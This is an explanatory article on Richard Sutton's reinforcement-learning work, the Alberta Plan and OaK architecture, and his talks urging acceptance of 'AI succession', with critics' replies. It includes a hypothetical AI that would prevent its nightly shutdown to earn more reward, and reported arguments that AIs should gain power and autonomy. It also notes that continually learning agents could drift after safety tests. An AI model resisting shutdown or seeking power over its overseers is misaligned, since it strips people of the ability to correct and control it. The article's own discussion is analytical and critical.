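# Richard Sutton's talks on AI succession and how they were received

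## Richard Sutton, reinforcement learning and the meaning of AI succession

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. Since about 2015 he has also told audiences that leading power and influence will pass from ordinary humans to AI systems and augmented humans (people whose abilities technology has extended), and that people should welcome the change. Since 2023 he has called this change "succession".

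### Career and standing

Sutton earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Stanford in 1978, when few universities offered one in computer science. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton*, he found psychology resistant to new ideas. He moved to the University of Massachusetts Amherst and completed a doctorate in computer science in 1984 under Andrew Barto. Over the following years he and Barto developed the central ideas and algorithms of reinforcement learning, and in 1998 they published the standard textbook. "We got together and said 'This should be a field,'" Sutton recalled in Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025), which puts the citations of that work at nearly 80,000. Sutton is chief scientific advisor at Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute.

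Sutton worked in the research laboratories of two telephone companies, GTE and AT&T, before joining the University of Alberta in 2003. He had advanced melanoma at the time and, according to a university profile, warned his first class that he might not be around to finish the course. He recovered and built a reinforcement learning laboratory there. In 2017 Alphabet, Google's parent company, hired him and two colleagues to head an Edmonton branch of its AI subsidiary DeepMind. He and the same colleagues wrote the Alberta Plan (2022), a research programme for machines that never stop learning. When DeepMind closed the branch in 2023, Sutton co-founded the non-profit Openmind Research Institute and joined Keen Technologies, the company of the programmer John Carmack.

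Jonathan Schaeffer, then the university's dean of science, placed Sutton among the top dozen or two computing scientists in the world. Sutton's former doctoral students include David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a grandmaster at the board game Go in 2016. Sutton's reputation rests on learning algorithms, so it lends much more weight to his views on whether machines will come to out-learn people than to his views on who should hold power afterwards. He might not object to that distinction, since he told Amii that "there are no authorities in science."

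### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings, acts on them and pursues a goal. After it acts, it receives a number called a reward, and its task is to maximize the total reward over the long run. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In *Creating Human-level AI*, a set of slides from about 2015, Sutton distinguishes reward from value. Reward measures how desirable things are right now, like pleasure or pain, while value is a prediction of future reward. People put up with a dentist's drill, for example, because they act on value rather than immediate reward.

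Take an agent in a room with two buttons. The left button pays 2 points and ends the round. The right button pays nothing but opens a second room, where the only button pays 10 points and ends the round. The agent starts out knowing none of this. It keeps one estimate for each of its two actions and one for being in the second room, and all three begin at zero. After every step it moves the relevant estimate halfway towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimate for wherever it has landed (zero, if the round is over):

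new estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (reward + estimate for the next room − old estimate)

The 0.5 is a step size that the designer picks. Four rounds might go like this.

| Round | Action | Points received | Estimate: left | Estimate: right | Estimate: second room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0, then 10 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | Right | 0, then 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
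| 4 | Right | 0, then 10 | 1 | 5 | 8.75 |

After the first round, the estimate for left is higher than the estimate for right. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would keep pressing left and never find the 10 points, so it has to experiment now and then. Its first experiment, in round 2, leaves the estimate for right at zero, because pressing right earned no points and led to a room whose estimate was still zero. But the room's estimate then rises to 5. In round 3, pressing right still earns no points, but it now leads to a room with an estimate of 5, so the estimate for right rises to 2.5. From then on, the agent prefers right without needing to experiment. With enough tries at both, the estimates would settle at 2 for left and 10 for right.

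This is temporal-difference learning, Sutton's best-known method, which he sums up in his slides as learning "a guess from a guess". In round 3 the estimate for right went up on entry to the second room, before the 10 points arrived. Sutton described the same process in chess to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). Capturing a piece raises the program's prediction that it will win, and that rise reinforces the move that led to the capture, long before the game ends.

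Nobody told the agent which button was correct, but somebody chose the reward for each button, and nothing in the arithmetic constrains that choice. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton told Patel. He said that for a chess program it is winning, and for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts. Making an AI system's goals fit what people intend or value, which researchers call alignment, is therefore a separate problem from making the system good at learning.

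### Seeking goals and predicting text

Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on large amounts of human text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further afterwards. In the two-button example, its training data would be a record of which buttons people had pressed. If they had all pressed left, it would learn to press left. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, can discover something its makers did not know, and Sutton cares mostly about that possibility. China Daily's *AI is entering its 'era of experience'* (2025) reports a Shanghai lecture in which he described most current machine learning as the transfer of knowledge people already have.

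Sutton also denies that language models have goals. He follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, so for him this means the models are not intelligent. Patel proposed that predicting the next word is a goal. Sutton answered that it "doesn't change the world", because the words arrive whether or not the model predicts them. He added that a model in conversation gets no signal about what it should have said, and does not change in response to an unexpected reply.

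Sutton's claim that language models have no goals is hard to accept as it stands. Patel pointed out that companies already apply reinforcement learning to language models, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he distinguished mathematics from the physical world, whose workings have to be learned from experience. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a long commentary on LessWrong, calls the denial of goals absurd and accuses him of essentialism. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that because people pursue goals, a system that learns to imitate them will probably pick up human goals and pursue them on its own account.

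Sutton's contrast holds up in only two respects. The systems differ in where their goals come from (a reward that somebody chose, or human behaviour that the system copied) and in whether they keep learning once they are in use. He calls this ongoing learning continual learning, and no current LLM does it in the way he wants. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he credits LLMs with roughly a quarter of intelligence. But he expects ordinary humans to be succeeded by goal-seeking agents that learn throughout their lives, and chatbots are a poor guide to what those agents would be like.

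Sutton (2019) explains his distrust of copied human knowledge in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay well known among AI researchers. Looking back over 70 years of the field, he finds one pattern repeating. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first and then stops helping, and eventually a general method that merely uses far more computation overtakes it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Two general methods, search and learning, seem to him to improve without limit as computers get cheaper, and he wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, rather than agents with people's past discoveries built in. The lesson is bitter because the human-centred approach loses. The essay makes no prediction about power or succession, and Sutton has since played it down, telling Patel that it was an observation about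 one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Four things "succession" can mean

People who argue about AI succession may mean any of four things: that AIs will become more capable than humans, that AIs will hold most of the power, that ordinary humans will matter less, or that humans will disappear. Someone can accept the first three and reject the last, and much of the disagreement over Sutton comes from moving between these claims as if they were the same.

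Sutton has said openly for years that future beings will be more capable than today's humans. In his slides from about 2015, he predicted "beings inevitably much more powerful than our current selves". In a keynote that Amii (2022) summarised, he spoke of understanding intelligence well enough to "create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence. The words in brackets include some of today's humans, or their descendants, among the successors.

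Sutton is almost as plain about power. He told Patel that, over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power. He didn't say what share they would gain, so "most of the power" is a slightly stronger claim than the one he makes there, though it is a fair reading of the word "succession". In his early slides, he describes AIs that "compete and cooperate with us" and calls for social, legal and political arrangements to make this work out well.

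Sutton himself also writes, on the last slide of the argument, that "inevitably, conventional humans will be less important." The word "conventional" again leaves open whether this applies to people who have augmented themselves.

The idea that humanity will disappear is mostly something others read into Sutton's views. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, headed his account of a 2023 talk by Sutton in the newsletter Import AI (2023) with the phrase "Us THEN The Machines", which suggests that humans leave before machines take over. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) quotes Sutton as saying that AIs would "displace us from existence" and that people should "bow out" when they can no longer contribute. Those phrases come from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used them in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* to announce his book *Robot*. Moravec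 wrote that robots "could" displace humans, where the quotation has "would", and he expected that people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first. The lines that follow in the quotation, about not fearing or resisting succession, are Sutton's. Sutton is presumably not much troubled by Moravec's passage, since he uses it to lead into that advice, but this is weak evidence that he predicts extinction.

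Better evidence comes from David A. Price's interview with Sutton for a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If humans really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK." Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, presents this and similar remarks as hope. Sutton said he would accept the end of humanity under a certain condition, which gives critics enough to object to, but he did not say that he hoped for it or predict that it would happen.

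### "It will happen" and "it is good"

Whether AI succession will happen is a separate question from whether it would be good, which depends on values. For example, the sun will eventually burn out, but hardly anybody thinks that is good.

Sutton often combines the claim that AI succession is inevitable with the claim that it is good. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture *The future of AI* presents AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development, "in which case" people should embrace it. In Singapore in June 2025, he also called it inevitable and predicted that the outcome would be an "unalloyed good", as NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had already objected to this reasoning in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He names Sutton among a group of thinkers and writes that many of them seem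 to confuse evolution with progress, because they see where evolution is heading and conclude that people should welcome it.

The objection fits the abstract better than it fits the interview with Patel. There Sutton argued that succession was inevitable but said its outcomes could be good, less good or bad. He gave separate reasons for optimism. People have tried to understand the mind for thousands of years, he said, and the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so there is less to fear from change. These reasons are open to dispute, but they do bear on whether succession would be good.

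If succession is inevitable, trying to stop it is a waste of effort, and people would do better to prepare. In 2023 Sutton advised people to "embrace it and prepare for it", but inevitability is only a reason to prepare. To embrace succession, people would also need a reason to think that what is coming is worth having.

Patel accepted every step of Sutton's argument that succession will happen but was still uneasy. He said that someone in Russia in the 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was doing badly and that things had to change, but would still have wanted to know what kind of change was proposed before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. He also said that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed.

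## Sutton's early case for sharing power with machines

Sutton had made the core argument of his 2023 talks eight years earlier. On 3 January 2015 he presented the slides *Creating Human-level AI: How and When?* in San Juan, Puerto Rico, at a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk among the overviews on the opening morning, just before one by Stuart Russell.

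The guests included Elon Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the founders of DeepMind. The organisers, who let in no journalists, wanted to find research that would bring out the benefits of AI while avoiding its dangers. One session was about whether people could contain a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than the ablest humans) or make it friendly. Sutton told the guests that "the hard problem" was sharing power.

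### The odds of human-level AI

Sutton began by asking whether human-level AI is possible. If people are biological machines, he reasoned, science will eventually work out how they function, and engineers will then find something to improve. Evolution moves in small steps and can get stuck on a design that no small step would improve. Engineers can make large changes, use materials unavailable to evolution and test designs much faster.

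Sutton thought people would "very probably, say 90%" build human-level AI, though humanity might destroy itself first. If it didn't, he expected economic incentives to drive the work, with each increment bringing a profit, so nobody would have to decide to build human-level AI. He thought governments were unlikely to succeed in forbidding or controlling it, because it was too valuable and there were "too many independent actors".

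On timing, Sutton gave a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never, which leaves 40% for some time after 2040. The 10% has to cover self-destruction, technical failure and a successful ban, so he must have thought a lasting ban very unlikely. The number of independent actors is weak support for that much confidence. Sutton compared AI to the splitting of the atom, and governments have kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, partly because the materials are hard to get. Whether a ban on AI could last depends largely on whether AI will need something equally scarce.

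Sutton called the dates an educated guess. He then showed a chart, credited to Hans Moravec, of the computing power that $1,000 buys, which he said doubles every 18 months. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold between 2015 and 2030, and about a hundred-thousandfold by 2040. Sutton also took from Moravec the idea of welcoming capable machines as heirs, whom Moravec called "mind children". He later quoted Moravec's lines about robots displacing people.

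Another slide plotted the strength of programs that play Go. They had improved steadily since about 2005, when programmers turned to Monte Carlo search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. Extending the line suggested that a computer would become world champion in 2025. But DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion, Ke Jie, in 2017. The blogger mastermaq (2018) reported in *Edmonton is a world leader in the science of artificial intelligence* that Sutton showed an Edmonton audience a list of recent advances that included both wins.

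The projection was eight years too slow because it assumed that programs would keep improving at the pace of the existing method. AlphaGo combined search with deep learning, which Sutton had described in the same talk as already dominating speech and object recognition. The mistake is a reason to distrust trend lines, whether they point to fast or slow progress. It is weak evidence about his dates for human-level AI, a much vaguer target than beating a champion at a board game.

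Sutton's forecast hardly changed afterwards. In the abstract for a February 2016 talk at the University of British Columbia, he wrote that superintelligences were "not imminent" but might well occur within our lifetimes. In the summer of 2022 he still put the chance of an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, according to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'* (2022). By then half of the fifteen years had passed, which should have lowered his estimate, but AlphaGo and the first large language models had also appeared, which should have raised it. Perhaps the two effects cancelled out, but more likely the figure was only ever a rough way of saying that such an AI could come soon.

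### The enslavement problem

If human-level AI is coming and nobody can stop it, people have to decide how to live with it. Sutton approached this through what he called the enslavement problem, which is how to avoid making AIs into slaves and ourselves into slave masters. He defined a slave as someone who works for another "against their will" and who would stop if not for coercion, force or chains. He called slavery morally wrong and said it does not work in the long run, because master and slave are adversaries by nature: "If we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries." He told the audience that many of them were nevertheless trying to make slavery work.

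The case includes a moral argument, which applies only to AIs that people can wrong, and a practical one, which applies to any machine whose goals conflict with its owners' restrictions. Suppose a laboratory rewards an AI for every experiment it completes and switches it off each night. Whether or not the AI feels anything, it would complete more experiments if it could prevent the shutdown, and a very capable one might find a way to do so.

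Researchers who worry about containing AI have much the same concern, but Sutton disagreed with them over the remedy. He wanted people to stop trying to coerce machines, whereas much alignment research aims to build machines that do not need to be coerced.

### Machines that want to help

Sutton's definition of a slave does not cover a machine that wants to do its work, because such a machine is not acting against its will. It would keep working if its owners removed every restraint, and it has no evident reason to become an adversary. Sutton in particular cannot easily dismiss the possibility of such a machine, since designers who can reward a program for winning at chess can at least try to reward one for being helpful, although they may fail.

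The philosopher Steve Petersen had examined this case eight years before the Puerto Rico talk. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defines a slave almost as Sutton does, as somebody forced to work against their will. He accepts that robots as intelligent as humans would be persons and that enslaving them would be wrong. But he argues that it is acceptable to create robots that want, from the start, to do jobs humans find unpleasant. Retrievers love fetching because breeders made them that way, and nobody wrongs them by letting them fetch. Petersen imagines a robot that takes intense pleasure in the smell of clean laundry, a desire he finds no more arbitrary than the human taste for tea.

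The obvious objection is that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer humans who love menial work, like the lower castes in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Petersen also feels this would be wrong, and he looks in the main ethical traditions for an explanation that would also rule out building the robots. A follower of Aristotle could say that the engineering takes away humans' natural way of flourishing, but robots have no nature beyond what their designers give them. A follower of John Stuart Mill could say that a life of laundry is poorer than one of friendship and philosophy, but the laundry robot has not lost a better life, because it would never have existed without that design.

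Petersen admits that this last reply runs into unsolved problems in population ethics, the study of which beings, and how many, it is good to create. So he has shown only that the wrong is hard to locate, not that there is none. He also requires that nobody own such a robot and that it be free to leave. If it reasons its way out of its love of laundry, he thinks making it continue would be slavery. He also rules out rewriting an existing person's desires to make them servile.

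That ban on rewriting desires is a problem for the continually learning agents Sutton wants to build. If one of them came to matter morally and then lost interest in serving, its makers could not adjust its reward to make it willing again. Even ordinary training might be a problem, because, as the philosopher Adam Bales notes, machine learning could amount to brainwashing if it changes desires a system already has.

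Bales sets that worry aside and argues against Petersen's conclusion in the case most favourable to it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) imagines AIs that matter morally, enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, could leave at any time and have wanted to serve since they came into existence. He points out that objections about ownership and force do not apply to them, but he still thinks that creating them would impair their autonomy, their capacity to govern themselves. Such an AI wants to cook only because some human wants to eat, and all its other wishes depend on human wishes in the same way.

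Bales compares the AI to the deferential wife, an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Many people think something has gone wrong with her autonomy even if she is content, and she at least has some wishes of her own, while the AI has only the desires that suit its makers. Bales assumes that autonomy depends on a person's history and relationships as well as their present state of mind, which some philosophers dispute. He claims only that there is a moral reason against creating willing servants, which other reasons could outweigh.

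If Bales is right, he repairs Sutton's moral argument but not his practical one. A servant that wants only to serve may be wronged, but it has no motive to rebel. Sutton's warning about superintelligent adversaries therefore applies only when designers fail to give a machine the goals they intended.

### Machines that nobody owes anything

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid the moral problem by not building machines that people can wrong. In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and says a servant need not be a person. She argues that humans decide what robots want, if only by deciding how they learn. A robot cannot find frustration distressing unless somebody programs it to, and she sees no reason to do that.

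Bryson argues that builders have a duty to make only robots to which their owners owe nothing. A robot's memory should be continuously backed up elsewhere and its body mass-produced, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a fire. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson later described this as a duty "not to build AI we are obliged to".

She would therefore reject Sutton's request that people extend their empathy to AIs, and she thinks misplaced empathy does harm. People have limited time and attention, and spending them on machines leaves less for each other. Institutions can also use machines to avoid responsibility. Her example is an unstaffed railway station where an early Sunday train fails to stop, and nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. Armies could similarly blame a robot for a killing.

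Sutton's point about independent actors is a partial answer to Bryson. If nobody can prevent the building of human-level AI, it is hard to see who could prevent the building of AIs with a claim to moral concern. People may therefore need a view on how to treat such AIs, even if Bryson is right about what builders ought to do. She also relies on designers' control over what robots want, but designers have much less control when they specify how a machine learns than when they write its goals by hand.

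### Losing entitlement and widening empathy

Sutton proposed accepting AIs instead of trying to control them. He said they would be like other people, except that they would differ more from one another and be less equal. He asked his listeners to do two things: "Lose your sense of entitlement" and "Include AIs in your circle of empathy". A few years later, in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star*, he traced the fear of AI to an old fear of newcomers. He said that newcomers and new technology end up taking the jobs that people didn't want anyway.

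The comparison with newcomers leaves out differences in power. Human immigrants have much the same abilities as the people already there, and a country's laws bind both groups because neither can ignore them, but AIs as powerful as Sutton expected might be able to. His slides don't describe any of the social and legal mechanisms he called for, and both of his steps are for humans to take. Including AIs in our circle of empathy doesn't ensure that they will empathize with us.

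Sharing power is also most dangerous in the cases it is meant to solve, because the machines that become adversaries under coercion are the ones whose goals conflict with ours. It is not hopeless, since people with conflicting goals often share power under law, but they usually manage it when no side can overrule the others.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that even kind machines would be a disaster if they held that much power. In *Why We Shouldn't Want to Be the Pets of Super-intelligent Machines*, he draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, in which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices without regard for their interests, even if that other party is benevolent and never does so. A pet with a loving owner is unfree in this sense, and Sparrow concludes that superintelligent AI would enslave humans even if it were friendly.

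By Sutton's definition, those humans would not be slaves, since nobody would be forcing them to work. Under Sparrow's more demanding standard they would be unfree, and so would a willing AI whose owners can switch it off as they please. Both sides would be free by that standard only if power were roughly balanced between them, and that balance seems unlikely to last if conventional humans come to matter less, as Sutton predicts.

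### The 2022 keynote

Sutton was still using the language of his 2015 slides when he spoke at AI Week in Edmonton on 25 May 2022. Amii's *AI Week 2022 Events on May 25* (2022) lists his talk, "The Road to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", as that day's closing academic keynote. Amii's *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022) is dated 22 April, about a month before the talk.

In Puerto Rico he had said that human-level AI would change how people work and play, their sense of self, life and death, and the goals they set for themselves and their societies. The keynote summary quotes him repeating this almost word for word, with "would" changed to "will". The goal had grown from beings "as intelligent as ourselves" to more intelligent ones, which he now spoke of creating or becoming. Becoming one might involve digitising oneself. He had told the university's magazine that if people could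 do this, a person who died could return from a backup, perhaps a thousand times, and would have to decide whether the copy was still the same person.

Amii lists the importance of accepting the change among the keynote's topics but does not mention slavery. Sutton had not dropped that concern. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a Toronto event in 2023, Sutton argued that it might be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. His 2015 slides had also placed AI at the start of an "age of design", in which designed things would become more prominent than things that copy themselves. He returned to this idea in the summer of 2022 while presenting the Alberta Plan to a University of Alberta audience. According to Amii, he described AI as the point where life can make more life "not through reproduction, but through design".

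## The Alberta Plan, Openmind and Keen Technologies

Sutton's remark about life making more life through design came from a presentation of the Alberta Plan, the research programme he was pursuing when he gave his 2023 talks on succession. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) describes a route to an agent that learns throughout its life and works out for itself how its world behaves. Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski had set up DeepMind's Edmonton office with Sutton. The three presented the work as a plan for the next five to ten years, aimed at understanding intelligence rather than applying existing methods.

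### An agent with no training phase

Sutton and his colleagues want the agent to learn from ordinary experience (its observations, actions and rewards), without special training data or human help. They also want it to learn at every moment rather than stop after a training period, a principle they call temporal uniformity.

The agent has to do all this with limited computing power, in a world far more complicated than itself. According to Amii, Sutton calls this the Big World Problem. Even a very clever agent can only approximate its world, and because the world keeps changing, an approximation that works today may fail later.

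The plan's basic design, the base agent, has four parts:

- Perception condenses everything the agent has experienced into a summary of its present situation, called the state.
- Reactive policies choose actions on the basis of that state.
- Value functions predict future reward, as the estimates did in the two-button example.
- A transition model, or world model, predicts which state and reward will follow from an action.

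In planning, the agent uses the transition model to try out imagined actions, then uses the results to improve its policies and values. The first three parts run at every step. Planning runs in the background because an agent that stopped to think would often act too late. A chess player does something similar when making a safe move while still working out a riskier one.

### The twelve steps

Sutton describes the Alberta Plan as a retreat because it takes each problem back to the simplest setting where it arises. Its steps run from single abilities to complete agents.

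| Step | What researchers would build |
|---|---|
| 1 | A predictor that never stops learning from a fixed set of inputs and adjusts its own learning speed |
| 2 | A predictor that also invents new features (combinations of inputs) and drops the poor ones |
| 3 | Predictions about a continuous stream of experience, where the past affects what comes next |
| 4 | An agent with one part that acts and another that evaluates the actions |
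| 5 | Predictions suited to maximizing average reward over an unending life |
| 6 | Control methods for such a life, with test problems that never restart |
| 7 | Planning aimed at average reward |
| 8 | A first complete prototype, whose world model looks one step ahead |
| 9 | Better ways to decide what to plan about and what to explore |
| 10 | A second prototype, which sets itself subtasks |
| 11 | A third prototype, OaK, which keeps replacing its least useful subtasks |
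| 12 | An agent that amplifies the intelligence of another agent or a person |

Step 1 shows how modest the early work is. In the two-button example, a designer fixed the step size at 0.5 for every estimate. Sutton and his colleagues want the system to set its own step sizes, with a different one for each input. Suppose a program predicts a shop's ice-cream sales from the temperature and the number of pigeons outside, and gives each a weight. After every prediction it adjusts both weights:

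new weight = old weight + step size for that weight × prediction error × input

If the prediction was 10 too low and both rescaled inputs are 1, a step size of 0.5 raises the temperature weight by 5, while a step size of 0.01 raises the pigeon weight by only 0.1. A program that found those step sizes itself would have learned that temperature matters and pigeons mostly don't, and it would adapt quickly if customers began to respond differently to heat. This is a simple case of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

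The steps are loosely ordered. Building a complete agent requires the right component abilities, but nobody knows exactly which ones are needed until someone has built such an agent, so the three researchers propose to work on both at once. They call the whole plan provisional and the last steps the least concrete.

None of the Alberta Plan's twelve steps deals with choosing the reward, so someone could complete all of them without making any progress on alignment.

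### How an OaK agent sets its own subtasks

OaK stands for "Options and Knowledge". An option is a way of behaving combined with a rule for when to stop, such as walking to the door and stopping there. The knowledge is what the agent learns about the results of following its options.

Suppose a robot earns points for delivering parcels in an office building and loses 1 point for every second it spends moving and 8 for every collision. One of its features is 1 when the robot is at the lift and 0 everywhere else. This feature helps the robot predict its rewards, so the robot ranks it highly and sets itself the subtask of reaching the lift, with an imaginary bonus of 10 points for stopping there added to the ordinary points. A crowded corridor takes 3 seconds and involves one collision, for a total of −3 − 8 + 10 = −1. An empty corridor takes 6 seconds, for a total of −6 + 10 = 4, so the robot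 learns to use the empty one.

That route becomes an option. The robot then learns a model of the option, which predicts roughly that following it from here leads to the lift and loses 6 points. The robot can now plan a delivery in a few large jumps (go to the lift, ride up, find the desk) instead of thousands of small movements. Sutton and his colleagues call this sequence STOMP, for subtask, option, model and planning.

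STOMP is Step 10 of the Alberta Plan, and Step 11, OaK, adds a constant review of the results. If the lift closes and the option no longer helps with any plan, the robot eventually deletes it and builds a subtask around another feature. The agent can also combine options, much as a pianist combines notes into a chord.

Sutton presented a newer version in August 2025 at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton. The abstract, which Amii published in *The OaK Architecture* (2025), puts building new features first in the sequence. It also gives every learned weight its own step size, which extends the idea of Step 1 to the whole agent. Features that help with planning are used to build more abstract ones. Sutton thinks that only computing power limits this process and that it could lead to superintelligence. He repeated the talk at the NeurIPS conference later that year. In 2026 he told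 an audience at MIT that he wanted a mind that "contains nothing specific to the world", according to the student newspaper The Tech (2026).

OaK was still a design rather than a working system in 2025. In the Edmonton lecture, Sutton rated the progress on each of its parts. His ratings, recorded by the blogger galtay, ranged from "seems done" to "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". He judged that some parts would be finished if researchers could get deep neural networks to learn continually. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* explains that new information tends to overwrite what a network already knows, and that over time the network loses its ability to learn at all. Continual learning, the subject of the Alberta Plan's first steps, was still the main obstacle three years into the plan.

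Some of the researchers who heard the lecture thought Sutton's proposals conflicted with his own "bitter lesson". Robin Chauhan, host of the podcast TalkRL, recorded their reactions outside the hall. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building structure into AI systems and then proposed so much of it. Beck argued that large language models already show that a network with memory, given enough data and tasks, can learn to plan and even learn to learn. Alex Goldie agreed with Sutton about which abilities an intelligent system needs, but thought designers should make sure a system can develop them rather than build them in by hand.

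Sutton's partial answer is that OaK contains only methods for acquiring knowledge, with no built-in knowledge of any particular domain, such as chess openings or grammar. But his critics applied *The Bitter Lesson* fairly. The essay gives reasons to expect a more general method to overtake systems built on human insights, and the belief that minds work by setting themselves subtasks is such an insight.

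Chauhan also relayed an argument from Joseph Modayil, who runs the research institute Openmind, that a squirrel became intelligent without reading the internet. Goldie replied that a baby squirrel doesn't start from nothing either, because evolution has given it many behaviours. This weakens the squirrel example as an argument for starting with a blank agent, but not as an argument for learning from experience.

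An OaK agent would choose its own subtasks, though not its ultimate goal of maximizing reward. The subtasks would also take the original rewards into account. If an unlocked door or a full battery turned out to be useful in nearly every plan, a robot using OaK would probably practise achieving it, even if its makers didn't want it to learn that skill. Continual learning would make the agent harder to supervise, because its skills might change considerably within months of passing a safety test.

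### Amplifying human intelligence

In Step 12, researchers would show that an agent can help a second agent, possibly a person, make decisions faster and better. Sutton and his colleagues imagine two versions. The "exo-cerebellum", named after the part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, would mainly supply predictions. Its wearer might feel a buzz shortly before a hazard appeared and then decide what to do. The "exo-cortex" would also form policies and make plans, and the researchers expect it to multiply its partner's intelligence.

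The last of the plan's twelve steps comes closest to the augmented humans whom Sutton counts among humanity's possible successors. He and his colleagues expected to research it alongside the other steps, and their demonstration requires only the second prototype, not OaK. So the plan doesn't imply that autonomous machines must come before augmented people, though the other eleven steps are all about building an autonomous agent.

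The exo-cerebellum leaves decisions to its wearer. The exo-cortex is a harder case, because a system that plans needs a reward to aim for, and The Alberta Plan does not specify whose reward that would be. If a person's exo-cortex did most of the planning and aimed for a reward that its manufacturer had chosen, much of the power gained would belong to the manufacturer, and it would be misleading to credit it to the augmented human.

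### Not a plan for transferring power

The Alberta Plan makes one judgement about AI's effect on society. Sutton and his colleagues say they are convinced that "more far-sighted and complex intelligence will overall be good for the world", while admitting that people can abuse any powerful technology. They don't argue for this conviction, and "good for the world" leaves open how good it would be for humans.

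The Alberta Plan is a technical roadmap, with no step on law, government, ownership or rights. "Control" in the plan mostly refers to an agent's influence over its own input signals, and "power" mostly refers to computing power. But a writer on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance reported that Sutton, speaking in Shanghai in 2023, had called for a reasonable plan for "transferring power to AI", and identified this as the Alberta Plan. The confusion is understandable, since Sutton did urge people that year to prepare for succession and did have a well-known plan.

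The Alberta Plan does not set out the social arrangements that Sutton called for in 2015, and it is unfair to call it a plot to hand the world over to AI.

### From DeepMind to Openmind

Alphabet closed DeepMind's Edmonton office in January 2023, five months after the plan first appeared. A spokesperson said the office was more expensive to run because it was the only international site DeepMind managed directly, according to The Canadian Press' *Alphabet to close Edmonton office of AI subsidiary DeepMind* (2023). Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Lays Off Some Staff, Closes Canadian Office* describes the closure as part of wider cost cuts. These are business reasons, unconnected with Sutton's views about the future. The company offered to relocate the researchers and engineers.

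Sutton thought the closure would shift DeepMind away from reinforcement learning and towards large language models. He told Kennedy-Glans (2023), in *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind*, that this would look like a mistake in the long run, but that he didn't claim to know which business decisions a company should make. He wanted to start a non-profit whose donors were "interested in seeing the research done rather than making money out of it". Kennedy-Glans compared this to OpenAI, and Sutton agreed, but he meant OpenAI before it became commercial.

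He announced the new organisation, the Openmind Research Institute, in a keynote in Edmonton that May. His former DeepMind colleague Joseph Modayil became its president. The institute describes its goal as understanding minds "well enough to build some", and promises to publish all its results without intellectual property restrictions.

Openmind's first large donation, $4.8 million, came from the Canadian branch of the Chinese technology company Huawei. Huawei had been unable to work with Canadian universities since 2021 but could still fund individual researchers, according to Academica's *UAlberta professor launches Openmind Research Institute with Huawei funding*. Neither side would seek intellectual property rights, and Openmind insisted that Huawei could not influence the research. The institute began work in Edmonton in November 2023.

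By June 2025 Sutton expected to put Openmind's headquarters in Singapore, though NUS News gives no date for the move. He said some countries make AI institutes sign agreements to keep their work from certain other countries, and Singapore doesn't. He said open publication would ensure that "no country can dominate and control this research output". Openmind started with Chinese money, so it also has practical reasons to prefer a country that doesn't require such agreements.

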